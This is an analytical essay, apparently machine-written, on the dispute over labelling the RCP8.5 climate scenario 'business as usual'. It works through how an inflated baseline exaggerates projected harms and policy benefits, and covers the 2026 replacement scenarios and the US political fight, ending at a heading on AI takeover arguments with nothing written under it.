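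They also cited Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, who had found a 35% chance that emissions would exceed those in RCP8.5 by the end of the century. That is far above the "virtually zero" of Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, but Christensen and colleagues studied uncertainty about long-run economic growth, while Ritchie and Dowlatabadi studied the supply of coal. A very rich world could demand far more energy than RCP8.5 provides and still not get it from coal. The slow income growth since 2005 is some evidence against the 35% estimate, though twelve years is a short period for testing a century-long forecast.

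### "100% accurate"

Field and McNutt defended the label differently in a 2021 letter in Issues in Science and Technology. They accepted that RCP8.5 had become unlikely and did not claim that emissions were following it. They argued that RCP8.5 describes continued reliance on fossil fuels with no climate policies in place, and that "business as usual" remained "100% accurate" as a description of such a world. A few lines later they conceded that using the phrase for a no-policy endpoint was "imprecise".

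Both statements can be true. If "business as usual" means only "without climate policy", RCP8.5 qualifies, because its modellers left climate policy out. Most readers, however, will take the phrase to mean that current conditions continue, and by 2021 those conditions included a good deal of climate policy. Similarly, Robertson's estimate of hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year describes an America without safety policies. A newspaper that called it the country's business-as-usual death toll would mislead its readers, even if it defined the term accurately in the small print.

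The label also hides how far RCP8.5 stood above the middle of the no-policy range. According to Skeptical Science, when researchers designed the RCPs, the median no-policy scenario reached about 7 watts per square metre and roughly 4°C of warming by the end of the century. An author could therefore truthfully describe RCP8.5 as a world without policy and still give readers an exaggerated idea of what would happen without policy.

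Field and McNutt argued that until recently it had been reasonable to expect high emissions in a world without policy. Unexpectedly, earlier work by Pielke and colleagues gives this some support. In 2008 they criticised no-policy scenarios for the opposite fault, assuming that economies would move away from carbon by themselves, which they called "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst". A researcher who chose a high baseline around 2010 was therefore not obviously careless.

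The defenders' boldest argument was that RCP8.5 had become unlikely partly because scientists' warnings about a high-emissions future had encouraged the policies and technologies that helped avoid it. If so, the lower emissions of the 2020s don't show that the no-policy baseline was wrong, since they occurred in a world with policy. This argument is logically sound, and it answers the simplest criticism of RCP8.5, which just compares the pathway with real emissions.

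Climate policy explains only part of the gap. Eos reports that the overestimates up to 2017 came mainly from slower income growth, which is not a climate policy. Policy also did not reduce the amount of coal that miners could recover, a problem that Field and McNutt do not mention. Policy probably helped make renewable energy cheap, but nobody in this exchange worked out how much it helped. They also did not settle whether alarming scenarios spur people to act, as Field and McNutt believed, or make them give up, as Hausfather and Peters feared.

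Other scientists who objected to Pielke and Ritchie's attack were willing to drop the label. A research scientist at Columbia University and NASA, whose letter appeared beside Field and McNutt's, agreed that RCP8.5 was not business as usual and called the phrase "sloppy wording". She was using the pathway to study what happens as the planet passes particular temperatures, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the world later stops at 3°C or keeps warming. Two NASA scientists wrote in another letter that "business as usual" was poorly defined when policy was changing so fast.

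### The IPCC's assessment in 2022

The IPCC took up the question in the part of its sixth assessment on cutting emissions. Several people from both sides of the dispute worked on the relevant chapter. Keywan Riahi, who had led the team behind RCP8.5, coordinated it with Roberto Schaeffer, and the lead authors included Peters and van Vuuren.

Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, estimated that the policies governments had implemented by the end of 2020 would lead to between 2.2°C and 3.5°C of warming by 2100, a range that includes Hausfather and Peters's estimate of 3°C. Annual greenhouse gas emissions would go from the equivalent of about 59 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2019 to between 47 and 67 billion tonnes in 2050. Neither end of that range would put the world on course for the 120 billion tonnes that RCP8.5 reaches in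 2100.

The chapter attributed the highest scenarios, with more than 5°C of warming, to rapid economic growth combined with "pervasive climate policy failures" that would reverse some recent trends. A future that requires some recent trends to reverse is not business as usual in the sense of carrying on as before. The critics had therefore won the argument about both the expected path and current policies. Field and McNutt's narrower claim still held, because researchers needed a no-policy baseline to measure what policy had achieved, but that was never a reason to use only the hottest baseline.

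The critics had not shown that extreme warming was impossible. Riahi and colleagues noted that warming of up to 5°C could not be excluded even in the groups of scenarios that contain most of the current-policies cases, because emissions might be higher and the climate's response stronger than expected.

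## How the choice of baseline changes the size of a projected harm

Cutting a warming estimate from 4.5°C to 2.8°C lowers it by a little over a third. If damage grows with the square of warming, the estimated harm falls by about 60%. The estimated benefit of climate policy falls by about three quarters, because a benefit is a difference between two futures:

avoided harm = harm in the baseline − harm with the policy

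Any excess in the baseline passes straight into the answer. (The subtraction also works with the probability of a disaster in place of its cost, which is the form that matters for AI.)

American regulators have had to make this kind of comparison since 1981, when the Reagan administration required a cost-benefit analysis before any new federal regulation. According to Pielke and Ritchie, analysts typically compare a future without the regulation to one with it, and treat the future without it as the most likely outcome if the government does nothing new. Using a worst case as the baseline gives the wrong answer, even if that scenario is good for other purposes.

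### A worked example

Suppose damage equals a constant k times the square of the warming, and a policy would hold warming to 2.0°C. Hausfather and colleagues give three possible baselines: 4.5°C for RCP8.5, 3.5°C for the average published no-policy scenario, and 2.8°C for current policies.

| Baseline | Harm in the baseline | Harm with the policy | Avoided harm | Avoided harm if k = 0.345 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
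| RCP8.5 (4.5°C) | 20.25k | 4k | 16.25k | 5.6% of world output |
| Average no-policy scenario (3.5°C) | 12.25k | 4k | 8.25k | 2.8% |
| Current policies (2.8°C) | 7.84k | 4k | 3.84k | 1.3% |

With RCP8.5 as the baseline, the policy looks about 4.2 times as valuable as it does with current policies (16.25 ÷ 3.84), while total harm is only 2.6 times as large (20.25 ÷ 7.84). Because k cancels out of both ratios, economists who disagree about how costly warming is would still get the same ratios. The percentages in the last column do depend on k. They use the value that fits estimates by Barrage and Nordhaus, who considered those estimates unreliable above 4°C.

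Avoided harm is more exaggerated than total harm because the same excess, 12.41k, is added to a smaller number. The exaggeration therefore grows as the policy's target approaches the true baseline. A policy that only held warming to 2.5°C would avoid 14k measured from RCP8.5, almost nine times the 1.59k measured from current policies.

This assumes that the policy limits warming to a fixed temperature, as an international target is meant to. The choice of baseline matters less for a measure that lowers warming by half a degree from whatever it would otherwise have been. That measure avoids 4.25k of harm against the RCP8.5 baseline and 2.55k against the current-policies one, so it looks about 1.7 times as valuable against RCP8.5. If a government has already decided to act and is choosing between targets of 2.0°C and 2.5°C, the difference in harm is 2.25k whatever the baseline.

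Nobody knows whether damage grows with the square of warming. *The Fifth National Climate Assessment*, a US government review, projects that each further increment of warming will do more damage than the last. This supports a curve that steepens but does not establish how fast. The following table compares RCP8.5 with current policies under three simple curves, again with a policy that reaches 2.0°C.

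| Damage rises with | Total harm looks larger by a factor of | Avoided harm looks larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| warming | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| warming squared | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| warming cubed | 4.2 | 6.0 |

The exact factor is uncertain, but the RCP8.5 baseline exaggerates avoided harm more than total harm under all three curves. A curve that jumps suddenly at 4°C would widen the gap, because only the RCP8.5 baseline exceeds that temperature.

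An inflated baseline exaggerates the benefits of climate policy. Hausfather and Peters warned that it also exaggerates the costs, so it can make a policy look like better or worse value than it is. In the worked example, the policy has to remove 2.5°C of warming from the RCP8.5 baseline but only 0.8°C from the current-policies one. If every degree cost the same to remove, RCP8.5 would make the cost look 3.1 times as large and the benefit 4.2 times as large, so the policy would seem about a third better value than it is. But the first cuts are usually the cheapest. If cost rose with the square of the degrees removed, RCP8.5 would make the cost look almost ten times as large, and the policy would seem less than half as good value as it is.

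An inflated baseline also gives past efforts too much credit. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C from the average no-policy scenario. Measured from RCP8.5, the reduction would be 1.7°C. If damage rises with the square of warming, using RCP8.5 overstates the damage already avoided by a factor of about 2.8.

### Presenting a worst case as the expected path

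Gordon (2014), in *Risky Business*, estimated what climate change would cost American regions and industries. Three prominent figures from business and politics, Michael Bloomberg, Henry Paulson and Tom Steyer, chaired the project. The estimates for coastal property drew particular notice:

- by 2050, property now worth $66 billion to $106 billion would likely be below sea level;
- by 2100, the range would be $238 billion to $507 billion;
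- there was a 1-in-20 chance of more than $701 billion by 2100.

All of these figures apply "if we continue on our current path", which Gordon also calls business as usual and defines as no new national policy or global action to limit climate change, and no investment in resilience. "No new policy" describes a current-policies baseline. But the figures were based on RCP8.5, as Resilience's *What Climate Change Will Do To The American Economy In 7 Charts* noted when the report came out. RCP8.5 is a high no-policy scenario, so readers who thought the figures showed the consequences of keeping current policies were seeing projections for a considerably worse case.

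The word "likely" makes the baseline's effect harder to spot. Gordon uses it for outcomes with at least a two-in-three chance if emissions follow RCP8.5. That chance accounts for uncertainty about how the climate and the sea will respond, but not about whether anyone will burn that much coal. The 1-in-20 figure is also conditional on RCP8.5. If emissions that high had, say, a one-in-ten chance, the combined chance would be 1 in 200, plus whatever the lower pathways contributed.

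The report was careful in other ways. Gordon kept likely outcomes apart from extreme ones and refused to combine the damage into a single national total. A high baseline was also easier to defend in 2014, after a decade of rapid growth in emissions, than it would be later.

The baseline hardly affects the 2050 estimate, because the pathways produce similar warming and sea levels for the next few decades. Even for 2100, it matters less for coasts than the square rule implies, because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly. In the Fourth National Climate Assessment (2018), switching from RCP8.5 to RCP4.5 avoided less than a quarter of the damage to coastal property by the end of the century, but 48% of Americans' wage losses from extreme heat in 2090 ($75 billion of $155 billion). A single correction factor for every study that used RCP8.5 would therefore be wrong for most of them.

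### Subtracting one pathway from another

The savings from switching pathways depend on which pathways are compared. The US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP), which coordinates federal climate research and produces the national assessments, chose the scenarios for the 2018 edition three years in advance. *U.S. Global Change Research Program General Decisions Regarding Climate-Related Scenarios for Framing* (2015) set RCP8.5 as the "high-end" scenario and RCP4.5 as the "low-end" one. The reasons were mostly practical. Climate results for these pathways already existed, the next generation of pathways would not be ready in time, and earlier assessments had used a similar pair of high and low cases.

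USGCRP did not call RCP8.5 business as usual or the expected path, so it avoided the mislabelling in the 2014 report. But it planned to compare damage under RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 to show the potential benefits of cutting emissions. Eos reported that extra deaths from extreme temperatures would cost well over $100 billion a year by 2090 under RCP8.5, and that RCP4.5 would reduce that cost by well over half. Emissions in RCP4.5 end the century about 85% below those in RCP8.5.

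Policy accounts for only part of that 85%. The pathways' designers warned against this comparison in 2010, and Pielke and Ritchie found a similar warning in the RCP database's online guidance that the differences between pathways cannot be read directly as the result of climate policy. USGCRP acknowledged in its guide to the finished assessment that RCP8.5 generally goes with faster population growth, less innovation and a dirtier energy supply than RCP4.5, and added that it had not evaluated whether these assumptions were feasible. Readers would have had to connect this information to the claims about benefits on their own.

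Differences in population can account for part of the emissions gap between pathways. Pielke points out, in a critique of the 2014 report that Heins reposted, that RCP2.6, the lowest pathway, has 3 billion fewer people than RCP8.5. RCP8.5 has 12 billion people in 2100, so if everything else were equal, the smaller population would cut emissions by 25% without any climate policy. But people in RCP8.5 are also relatively poor, which holds its emissions down, so adjusting for population would not isolate the effect of policy.

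Pielke concludes that policy cannot "move" the world from one pathway to another. This is true of the societies the pathways describe, since a carbon tax would not reduce the population by 3 billion, but policy can change the amount of heating. Riahi and colleagues lowered the forcing in the RCP8.5 storyline to the level of each of the other pathways without changing its population.

Subtracting the harm projected under one pathway from the harm projected under another can still be useful if researchers apply both climates to the same society. Gordon's coastal figures count existing property, so they don't depend on the number of people in 2100. Comparing such figures for two pathways would show how much more damage the hotter climate does, but not how much of the difference to credit to climate policy rather than other causes. By the 2020s, projections based on existing policies were already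 closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5, so a good part of the $75 billion in wages would probably be saved without a new law.

### Dropping the condition

When the 2018 assessment came out, the New York Times warned in a headline that climate change could shrink the American economy by "as much as 10 percent" by 2100. Other outlets repeated the figure, according to Grist's *Here's what everyone is getting wrong about the climate report*, which traced it to an outlier on one of the assessment's graphs.

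The estimate came from a 2017 study in *Science* led by the economist Solomon Hsiang, who had also co-led the research for Gordon's report. It requires about 8°C of warming, according to Axios' *Where the alarming economic damage stat in the new climate report came* (2018). The average projection under high emissions was 4 to 4.5°C. In *Will global warming shrink US GDP 10%*, published by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), one of the study's co-authors put the chance of warming severe enough to do that much damage below 1 in 100 and said the researchers had been describing risks, "not making predictions of the future".

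The 10% figure depended on both very high emissions and an unusually strong climate response. The words "as much as" kept the headline technically accurate, but readers could not tell from them how remote the possibility was.

Readers can also use the study to recalculate the loss on a lower baseline. Axios reports that the study found an average loss of 1.2% of US output for each degree of warming. Applying that rate at every level of warming is a simplification, but it reproduces the headline figure.

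| Case | Warming | Loss of US output |
|---|---|---|
| The headline | 8.3°C (15°F) | 10.0% |
| RCP8.5, central estimate | 4.5°C | 5.4% |
| Average no-policy scenario | 3.5°C | 4.2% |
| Current policies | 2.8°C | 3.4% |
| A policy that reaches the 2.0°C target | 2.0°C | 2.4% |

The loss under current policies is about a third of the headline figure, mostly because it assumes a central climate response instead of an extreme one. That change alone, with RCP8.5 kept, removes 4.6 percentage points. Replacing RCP8.5 with current policies, which is the change at issue in the dispute about business as usual, removes another 2. A newspaper that used RCP8.5 but reported the middle of the range would have avoided most of the exaggeration.

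The baseline matters more when estimating the value of policy. Holding warming to 2.0°C saves 3.0% of output relative to RCP8.5, but about 1.0% relative to current policies.

Neither column of numbers is a forecast of the American economy. The study's co-author told EPIC that the 10% was in one sense an overestimate, because it assumed the economy would not respond to climate change. Amir Jina, another of the researchers, told Axios that the study might underestimate the losses, because it covered only the parts of the economy that researchers had studied well. Jina still called the losses at 4 to 4.5°C "large and shocking and terrible".

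The missing condition also made the assessment easier to attack. When a reporter asked President Trump about the devastating economic effects, he replied, "I don't believe it." Grist, which is not sympathetic to Trump, thought the answer deserved a second look. Most of the assessment did not depend on the statistic, but the University of Chicago's *National Average Economic Damage in USA* describes how critics, including the White House, used it to call the whole assessment "radical" and "extreme".

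### The damage at each degree

A wrong baseline changes how much warming people expect, but not the estimated damage from a given amount of warming. If 3°C of warming would cost the world 3.1% of its output, that loss would be the same whether 3°C is the likely result of current policies or an optimistic hope. Scientific American's *The Worst Climate Scenarios May No Longer Be the Most Likely* reported research suggesting that climate models generally predict the response to a given amount of emissions well, so the models are not the source of the error either.

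Damage estimates can also change for reasons other than the baseline. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC has raised its assessment of the risk at a given level of warming in all five broad categories it tracks. Someone who lowers the baseline but keeps an old damage curve has updated only half of the calculation. Under the square rule, k would have to be 2.6 times as large for the projected harm at 2.8°C to equal the harm previously expected at 4.5°C. The IPCC's finding shows that the risks went up, but it does not give a value for k.

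Damage at a given temperature also depends partly on the pathway. RCP8.5 exposes 12 billion fairly poor people to the heat, and it reaches 3°C decades earlier than current policies would, which leaves less time to build sea walls or breed hardier crops. Researchers who want to reuse an RCP8.5 result at a lower temperature need to check what population it assumed and how quickly the warming occurred. A study that reports deaths at 3°C for a stated population can be reused with a different baseline, but one that gives only a total for 2100 will probably have to be run again.

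## Why RCP8.5 was replaced in 2026, and what a worst case is still for

Researchers will have to redo much of this work anyway, because the standard scenarios have changed. In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the seven scenarios that climate modellers will run for the IPCC's next assessment. None of them comes near RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 this century.

Van Vuuren and colleagues called emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy, and recent emissions. Their test is whether a scenario's likelihood is more than negligible, but they calculated no cut-off and acknowledge that applying the test is subjective. The scenarios also leave out climate damage, so the highest one is plausible only if more than 3°C of warming does not slow the economy causing it by much.

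Hausfather and Peters had asked in 2020 for at least rough probabilities. Other researchers have published probabilistic projections of emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues thought these depended on choices that too few people in the field share, and left likelihoods to later research. They may be right about the field, but users once again have a severe scenario without probabilities, and some will assume their own.

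### The new range

The scenario designers released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. The full climate models are still running, so the warming figures below are Hausfather's estimates from a simple climate model.

| Scenario | What happens | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (middle result and 90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | governments roll back climate policy and clean technology stalls | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
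| High-to-Low | like High until mid-century, then deep cuts | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | the policies of 2025 continue | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | like Medium until 2040, then cuts | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | late cuts, then very large removal of carbon dioxide from the air | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
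| Very Low | the fastest cuts that seem plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The final versions barely changed the results. The preliminary versions had given the same 3.3°C for High and 2.8°C for Medium. The chance that Medium would pass 4°C by 2100 rose from about 2% to about 3%. In the previous section's worked example, replacing 2.8°C with 2.9°C would lower the policy's apparent value against RCP8.5 from 4.2 to 3.7 times its value against current policies.

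The top of the range changed far more. The highest pathway in each of the three previous generations of scenarios led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming in 2100, according to Hausfather. The new High scenario leads to 3.3°C and has half the carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5. Its designers wanted emissions "as high as plausible", and they say it is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

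None of the seven scenarios is a no-policy baseline. The range starts from current policies, and the other scenarios strengthen or weaken them. Much of the mislabelling of RCP8.5 began when researchers picked the hottest scenario because it was the only one without policy. They no longer have that reason, but they also can't use the new set to measure how much existing policies have already achieved.

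The bottom of the range also rose. The lowest of the previous scenarios had emissions falling quickly from 2020, which did not happen. Very Low allows almost three times as much carbon dioxide as that scenario did, and its peak warming has about a 90% chance of exceeding 1.5°C. Gavin observes that people seem less bothered when optimistic scenarios go out of date.

### Progress, or a corrected mistake

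If RCP8.5 is the baseline, climate policy and clean energy seem to have prevented about 1.7°C of warming. Hausfather and colleagues instead start from the average no-policy scenario, which reaches 3.5°C, and credit policy and clean energy with only about 0.7°C. They call the true figure unknowable because it depends on a world that never existed. But two outside estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement were close to their 3.5°C baseline. The International Energy Agency estimated 3.5°C, and Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows national climate policies, estimated 3.6°C.

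The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes between a risk that people have lowered and a risk that new evidence shows was lower all along. On Hausfather and colleagues' figures, both happened. About 1.0°C of the apparent fall in projected warming comes from no longer treating an unusually high scenario as the baseline, so the danger was never that large. People's actions account for the other 0.7°C.

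Pielke thinks scientists are claiming too much credit. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he tells a story about a boy who grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16. The boy's worried parent extends the trend and calculates that he will be nine feet tall at 28, and a doctor recommends a balanced diet and regular check-ups. The boy stops growing at 6 feet 2 inches, and the parent congratulates himself on averting the worst case.

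Pielke argues that a scenario's plausibility depends on the theory and evidence available when modellers build it, not on what happens afterwards. He picks out three assumptions that he says were already unreasonable in 2011: the huge growth in coal, the conversion of coal into liquid fuel to replace oil, and slower improvement in solar panels. Solar costs had been falling for decades, and Pielke says that their later fall continued this trend and that RCP8.5 was wrong to assume a slowdown.

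Pielke is right that policy didn't save the world from RCP8.5, and Hausfather and colleagues mostly agree. They write that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome, even in a world that ignored climate change, and that a tripling of emissions may not have been particularly plausible in 2011. Pielke's complaint fits some other statements better. In remarks he quotes, Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the IPCC's working group on climate science, attributed the lower scenarios to the many climate policies that countries had developed before and with the Paris Agreement. Vautard didn't mention there that the old pathway had been unlikely from the start.

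The story about the boy applies less well to the remaining 0.7°C, because check-ups have almost no effect on height, whereas a carbon tax or a subsidy for wind farms does affect emissions. Hausfather and colleagues think a doubling of emissions was a realistic prospect in 2011, when emissions had risen 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive. Showing that emissions were never going to triple does not settle whether they would have doubled.

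The two sides also explain cheap solar power differently. Pielke treats it as a long technological trend that modellers should have expected to continue. Hausfather and colleagues reply that governments helped to create the trend. The US Department of Energy paid for research in the 1970s, Germany and Japan subsidised installation in the 1990s and 2000s, and China later invested heavily in manufacturing. Both accounts can be right. But governments had several motives for supporting solar power, so the 0.7°C is an estimate for policy and technology together, and climate policy's share must be smaller.

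The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had found the doubtful assumption of a return to coal in almost all of an earlier collection of no-policy scenarios. If the collection that Hausfather and colleagues averaged has the same bias, the 3.5°C starting point is too high and some of the 0.7°C also comes from correcting a mistake. But Hausfather and colleagues note that their collection dates from 2022 and already includes some of the fall in clean energy costs since 2011, which would make the starting point too low and the credit too small. Nobody has published an estimate that corrects for both.

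It matters how much of the fall is real progress, because progress can be undone. If governments abandoned their climate policies, the danger those policies had reduced would grow again, but danger that existed only in a model's assumptions would not. The High scenario gives a rough idea of the setback. It combines a policy rollback with slower technical progress, and it ends the century 0.4°C warmer than Medium. That is serious extra warming, but it does not bring back RCP8.5, because people would still know how to build cheap solar panels after subsidies were repealed.

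### What a severe scenario can show

Researchers who never thought RCP8.5 was likely still had reasons to use it, one of them statistical. Climate models reproduce the natural year-to-year variation in weather, which can hide a small effect of greenhouse gases. Averaging several runs of a model reduces this variation, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so an effect half as large needs four times as many runs to stand out equally clearly. With a fixed amount of computer time, a modeller studying how a region's rainfall responds to heating can learn more from an extreme scenario than from a mild one.

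Gavin Schmidt, writing on RealClimate, describes another use for a worst-case scenario. For its last assessment, the IPCC wanted to know what the climate looks like at 2°C, 3°C and 4°C of warming. Researchers took each model's results from the years when it reached a given level of warming and averaged them across models. SSP5-8.5 was the only scenario in which enough models reached 3°C and 4°C. How a model reached that level hardly mattered for this purpose, although it does matter for anything that responds slowly, such as sea level.

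Gavin's argument about ice sheets is weaker. Even with the heating of RCP8.5, none of the models in one large comparison simulated Greenland's ice melting as fast as it actually was. He suggests that when models are not sensitive enough, an unrealistically high scenario may produce a more realistic result. That could happen, but it relies on one error cancelling another, and nobody would know whether they were the same size. It would be better to fix the ice models and, until then, tell coastal planners that the projections are probably too low.

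*The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (Dessler, 2026) defends RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 as guides to temperature. Most damage depends on how hot the world gets, and the climate may be more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the central estimate. Dessler ran an older, middling scenario, SSP2-4.5, through 841 versions of a simple climate model, all consistent with observed warming. In 0.5% of the runs, or about four, the world ended the century hotter than in a typical run of SSP5-8.5. He concludes that the temperatures in the high-emissions scenarios are plausible despite their implausible emissions.

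One chance in 200 is small, but planners take such odds seriously. European insurers, for instance, must hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in 200. Hausfather's 3% chance of passing 4°C by 2100 under Medium is six times Dessler's figure, and Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* notes that such a strong increase cannot be ruled out because recent warming has been faster than expected.

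Dessler admits that researchers could study this danger directly, by combining moderate emissions with a sensitive climate, but says that few studies have done so. The new modelling round should help, because most of its runs start from emissions instead of fixed concentrations of carbon dioxide. If warming makes forests and oceans absorb less carbon, the extra heating will appear in the results. Until researchers do this work, SSP5-8.5 is a stand-in, and anyone who uses it that way has to state how likely its outcome is. A council can reasonably design a sea wall for a 1-in-200 outcome, but it will probably waste money if it mistakes that outcome for the expected one.

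Under the Medium scenario, there is a 3% chance of 4°C of warming. The damage curve from Barrage and Nordhaus gives a loss of about 5.5% of world output at 4°C and about 2.9% at 2.9°C. If that curve is right, outcomes above 4°C account for only about 6% of the total expected damage under Medium, and a planner could almost ignore them. But Barrage and Nordhaus did not trust their curve above 4°C. If the true loss there were ten times as large, those outcomes would account for more than a third of the expected damage. The case for planning around a worst case therefore depends mostly on what happens at high temperatures, where there is the least evidence.

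Luke Kemp and colleagues made this point in 2022, when they called for far more research on catastrophic outcomes. Bove (2022) reported the appeal for Fortune in *Start considering the worst-case ‘mass extinction’ scenarios of climate change*, and Inside Climate News covered it under the headline *Scientists Say It’s ‘Fatally Foolish’ To Not Study Catastrophic Climate Outcomes*. Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated.

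Researchers may have studied extreme emissions too much and extreme consequences too little. Pielke (2026) estimates in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* that researchers still publish about 30 studies a day that use RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5. But most of these studies apply extreme heating to one crop or one coastline at a time, without examining whether several failures together could cause a famine or a war. Research on those consequences does not require RCP8.5, since a study of famine at 4°C can use the Medium emissions scenario and assume that the climate warms unusually strongly in response.

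Pielke and Gavin disagree less about the scientific uses of severe scenarios than their tone suggests. In a reply under Gavin's post, Pielke wrote that extreme scenarios have plenty of legitimate exploratory uses. Gavin conceded that banks and consultants had treated scenarios as real predictions, and that people planning for climate change had often assumed a particular pathway was the most likely one. Both want the scenarios updated much more often, and Gavin wants yearly updates if someone will fund them.

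They disagree about who should consider the extreme case. Pielke would separate exploratory research from the information given to decision makers. He thinks decision makers need a credible account of where the world is heading under current policies, and that an implausible scenario is worse than useless to them. That is sensible advice for a bank valuing its loans. It is less convincing for another of his examples, an engineer designing a flood barrier, because a barrier is meant to withstand unlikely events. The engineer needs the central estimate, but also a severe case that could happen and some idea of its odds.

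### Pielke and the new High scenario

If people began misusing RCP8.5 because it was a severe scenario with no probability attached, they could misuse the High scenario in the same way. Pielke has made three versions of this charge, some stronger than others.

In May 2026 he wrote that High still relied on the "return to coal". He cited a passage in which Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario burns considerably more fossil fuel than the world's known reserves, though less than its total resources. They add that future prices and technology could make the extra fuel worth extracting. This is the reasoning in Rogner's 1997 theory, which they cite and which had led to errors about coal in the earlier models.

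Pielke dropped most of this charge once the final data came out. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), he found that coal use in High reaches 247 exajoules in 2100, 1.5 times the 2025 level, and that coal keeps roughly its present share of the world's energy. He called this extreme and unlikely, but plausible.

He then raised a better objection, about the carbon released per unit of energy. In his units, it fell from 0.795 in 1900 to 0.516 in 2024, or about 0.4% a year, mostly before governments had any climate policy. If the trend continued, it would be about 0.370 in 2100. In High, it declines at the usual rate until 2050 and then stops improving, so it is 0.471 in 2100. With everything else unchanged, following the trend would make High's emissions from energy about a fifth lower in 2100.

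Pielke asks for a justification, and Van Vuuren and colleagues have given only a general one. High departs sharply from current trends: countries compete instead of cooperating, and shortages of materials might keep solar panels and batteries from getting cheaper. This doesn't explain why the change should come in 2050. Still, the objection would be far more serious for a baseline than for a worst case. Anyone who labels a scenario "business as usual" has to explain why a century-old trend would stop, but it is reasonable to use a worst case to test what problems would follow if it did.

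The third charge concerns the period after 2100. In September 2026 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the New York Times that the high-end warming sometimes called a worst case was still "very much on the table". Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, calls this a Trojan horse for RCP8.5. By his calculation, High emits essentially as much carbon dioxide in total by 2150 as RCP8.5 does by 2100, so extending the time horizon by 50 years brings back the warming in RCP8.5.

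The odds are much worse for 2150 than for 2100. In Hausfather's September analysis, the chance of passing 4°C under the Medium scenario rises from 3% by 2100 to one in four by 2150. Under High, the chances by 2150 are around 60% for passing 4°C and roughly 20% for passing 5°C. Pielke quotes a companion piece to the newspaper article in which Hausfather puts these at about 70% and 30%. The reason for the difference is unclear.

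These odds depend on emissions after 2100, which no energy model produced. Van Vuuren and colleagues extended the curves by simple rules because they thought energy models were of limited use so far ahead. Even the shape of High's extension is unsettled. In May, Hausfather and colleagues described its emissions after 2100 as flat or modestly declining, but Pielke's chart of the September version shows them still rising in 2150. So Pielke is right to object when the newspaper article calls such results "forecasts", which repeats the old mistake of treating a projection as a prediction.

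He goes too far, though, in suggesting that the extension tells decision makers nothing. Warming continues for as long as people keep adding carbon dioxide to the air, and a child born today could be alive in 2100 and have children who live to see 2150. "If emissions never fall, the world will probably pass 4°C in the next century" is true and useful, as long as the writer keeps the "if". Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, comes closer to this by presenting the chances of 2°C, 3°C and 4°C as a set of risks and attributing 4°C to very bad luck with the climate.

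Pielke's own alternative is much cooler. Pielke (2026), in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, keeps only the scenarios that agree with recent emissions and near-term energy projections. None of them has a central estimate above 3°C, and the middle estimate is 2.1°C. His set is closer to an expected path than Medium is, because it includes futures in which governments do more. But as Pielke has pointed out elsewhere, a collection of scenarios is not a probability distribution. The middle of his set depends on which scenarios modellers chose to publish, and many of them were studying how to meet ambitious targets. His figures are also central estimates, so they are little help in judging the danger from an unusually sensitive climate.

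### The dispute in Washington

The argument had become political before the new scenarios appeared. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 on "gold standard science" criticised federal agencies for relying on RCP8.5. A year later, in the post that Carbon Brief found to be false, he said good riddance to the pathway and called the UN's projections "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Hausfather and colleagues thought this ironic because his administration was rolling back climate policy and ordering coal plants to stay open, which moves the world towards the High scenario.

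On 25 August 2026 the administration proposed an amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment, the government review published in 2023. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila write in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that it would add caveats calling the worst-case projections implausible. Dessler says it would basically remove references to the two highest pathways. The public had 15 days to comment.

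The case for the amendment resembles Pielke's. One supporter told The Daily Wire that high-emissions scenarios had begun as stress tests and had somehow turned into business as usual, and that many of the assessment's chapters relied on them. Dessler found 98 passages in the assessment that mention RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5. Ninety describe the pathway as "high" or "very high", eight have no description in the same sentence, and none describes it as business as usual. The assessment therefore avoided the mislabelling, but it could still have included too many severe results and too few moderate ones, which counting labels would not detect.

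Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agrees in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026) that RCP8.5 is not an expected or business-as-usual scenario, but asks the government to withdraw the whole amendment. Kopp wants the sixth assessment to address the new scenarios through normal peer review.

According to *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin, 2026), the amendment instructs agencies not to treat the worst case as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant". Almost every scientist in this dispute would now agree with ruling out the first five labels. Ruling out the last is mistaken, because a scenario's severity can make it relevant to policy even if nobody expects it to happen. A federal engineer who took that part literally could not use the scenario even to check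 whether a dam would hold.

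## What arguments for AI takeover as the default assume about the response

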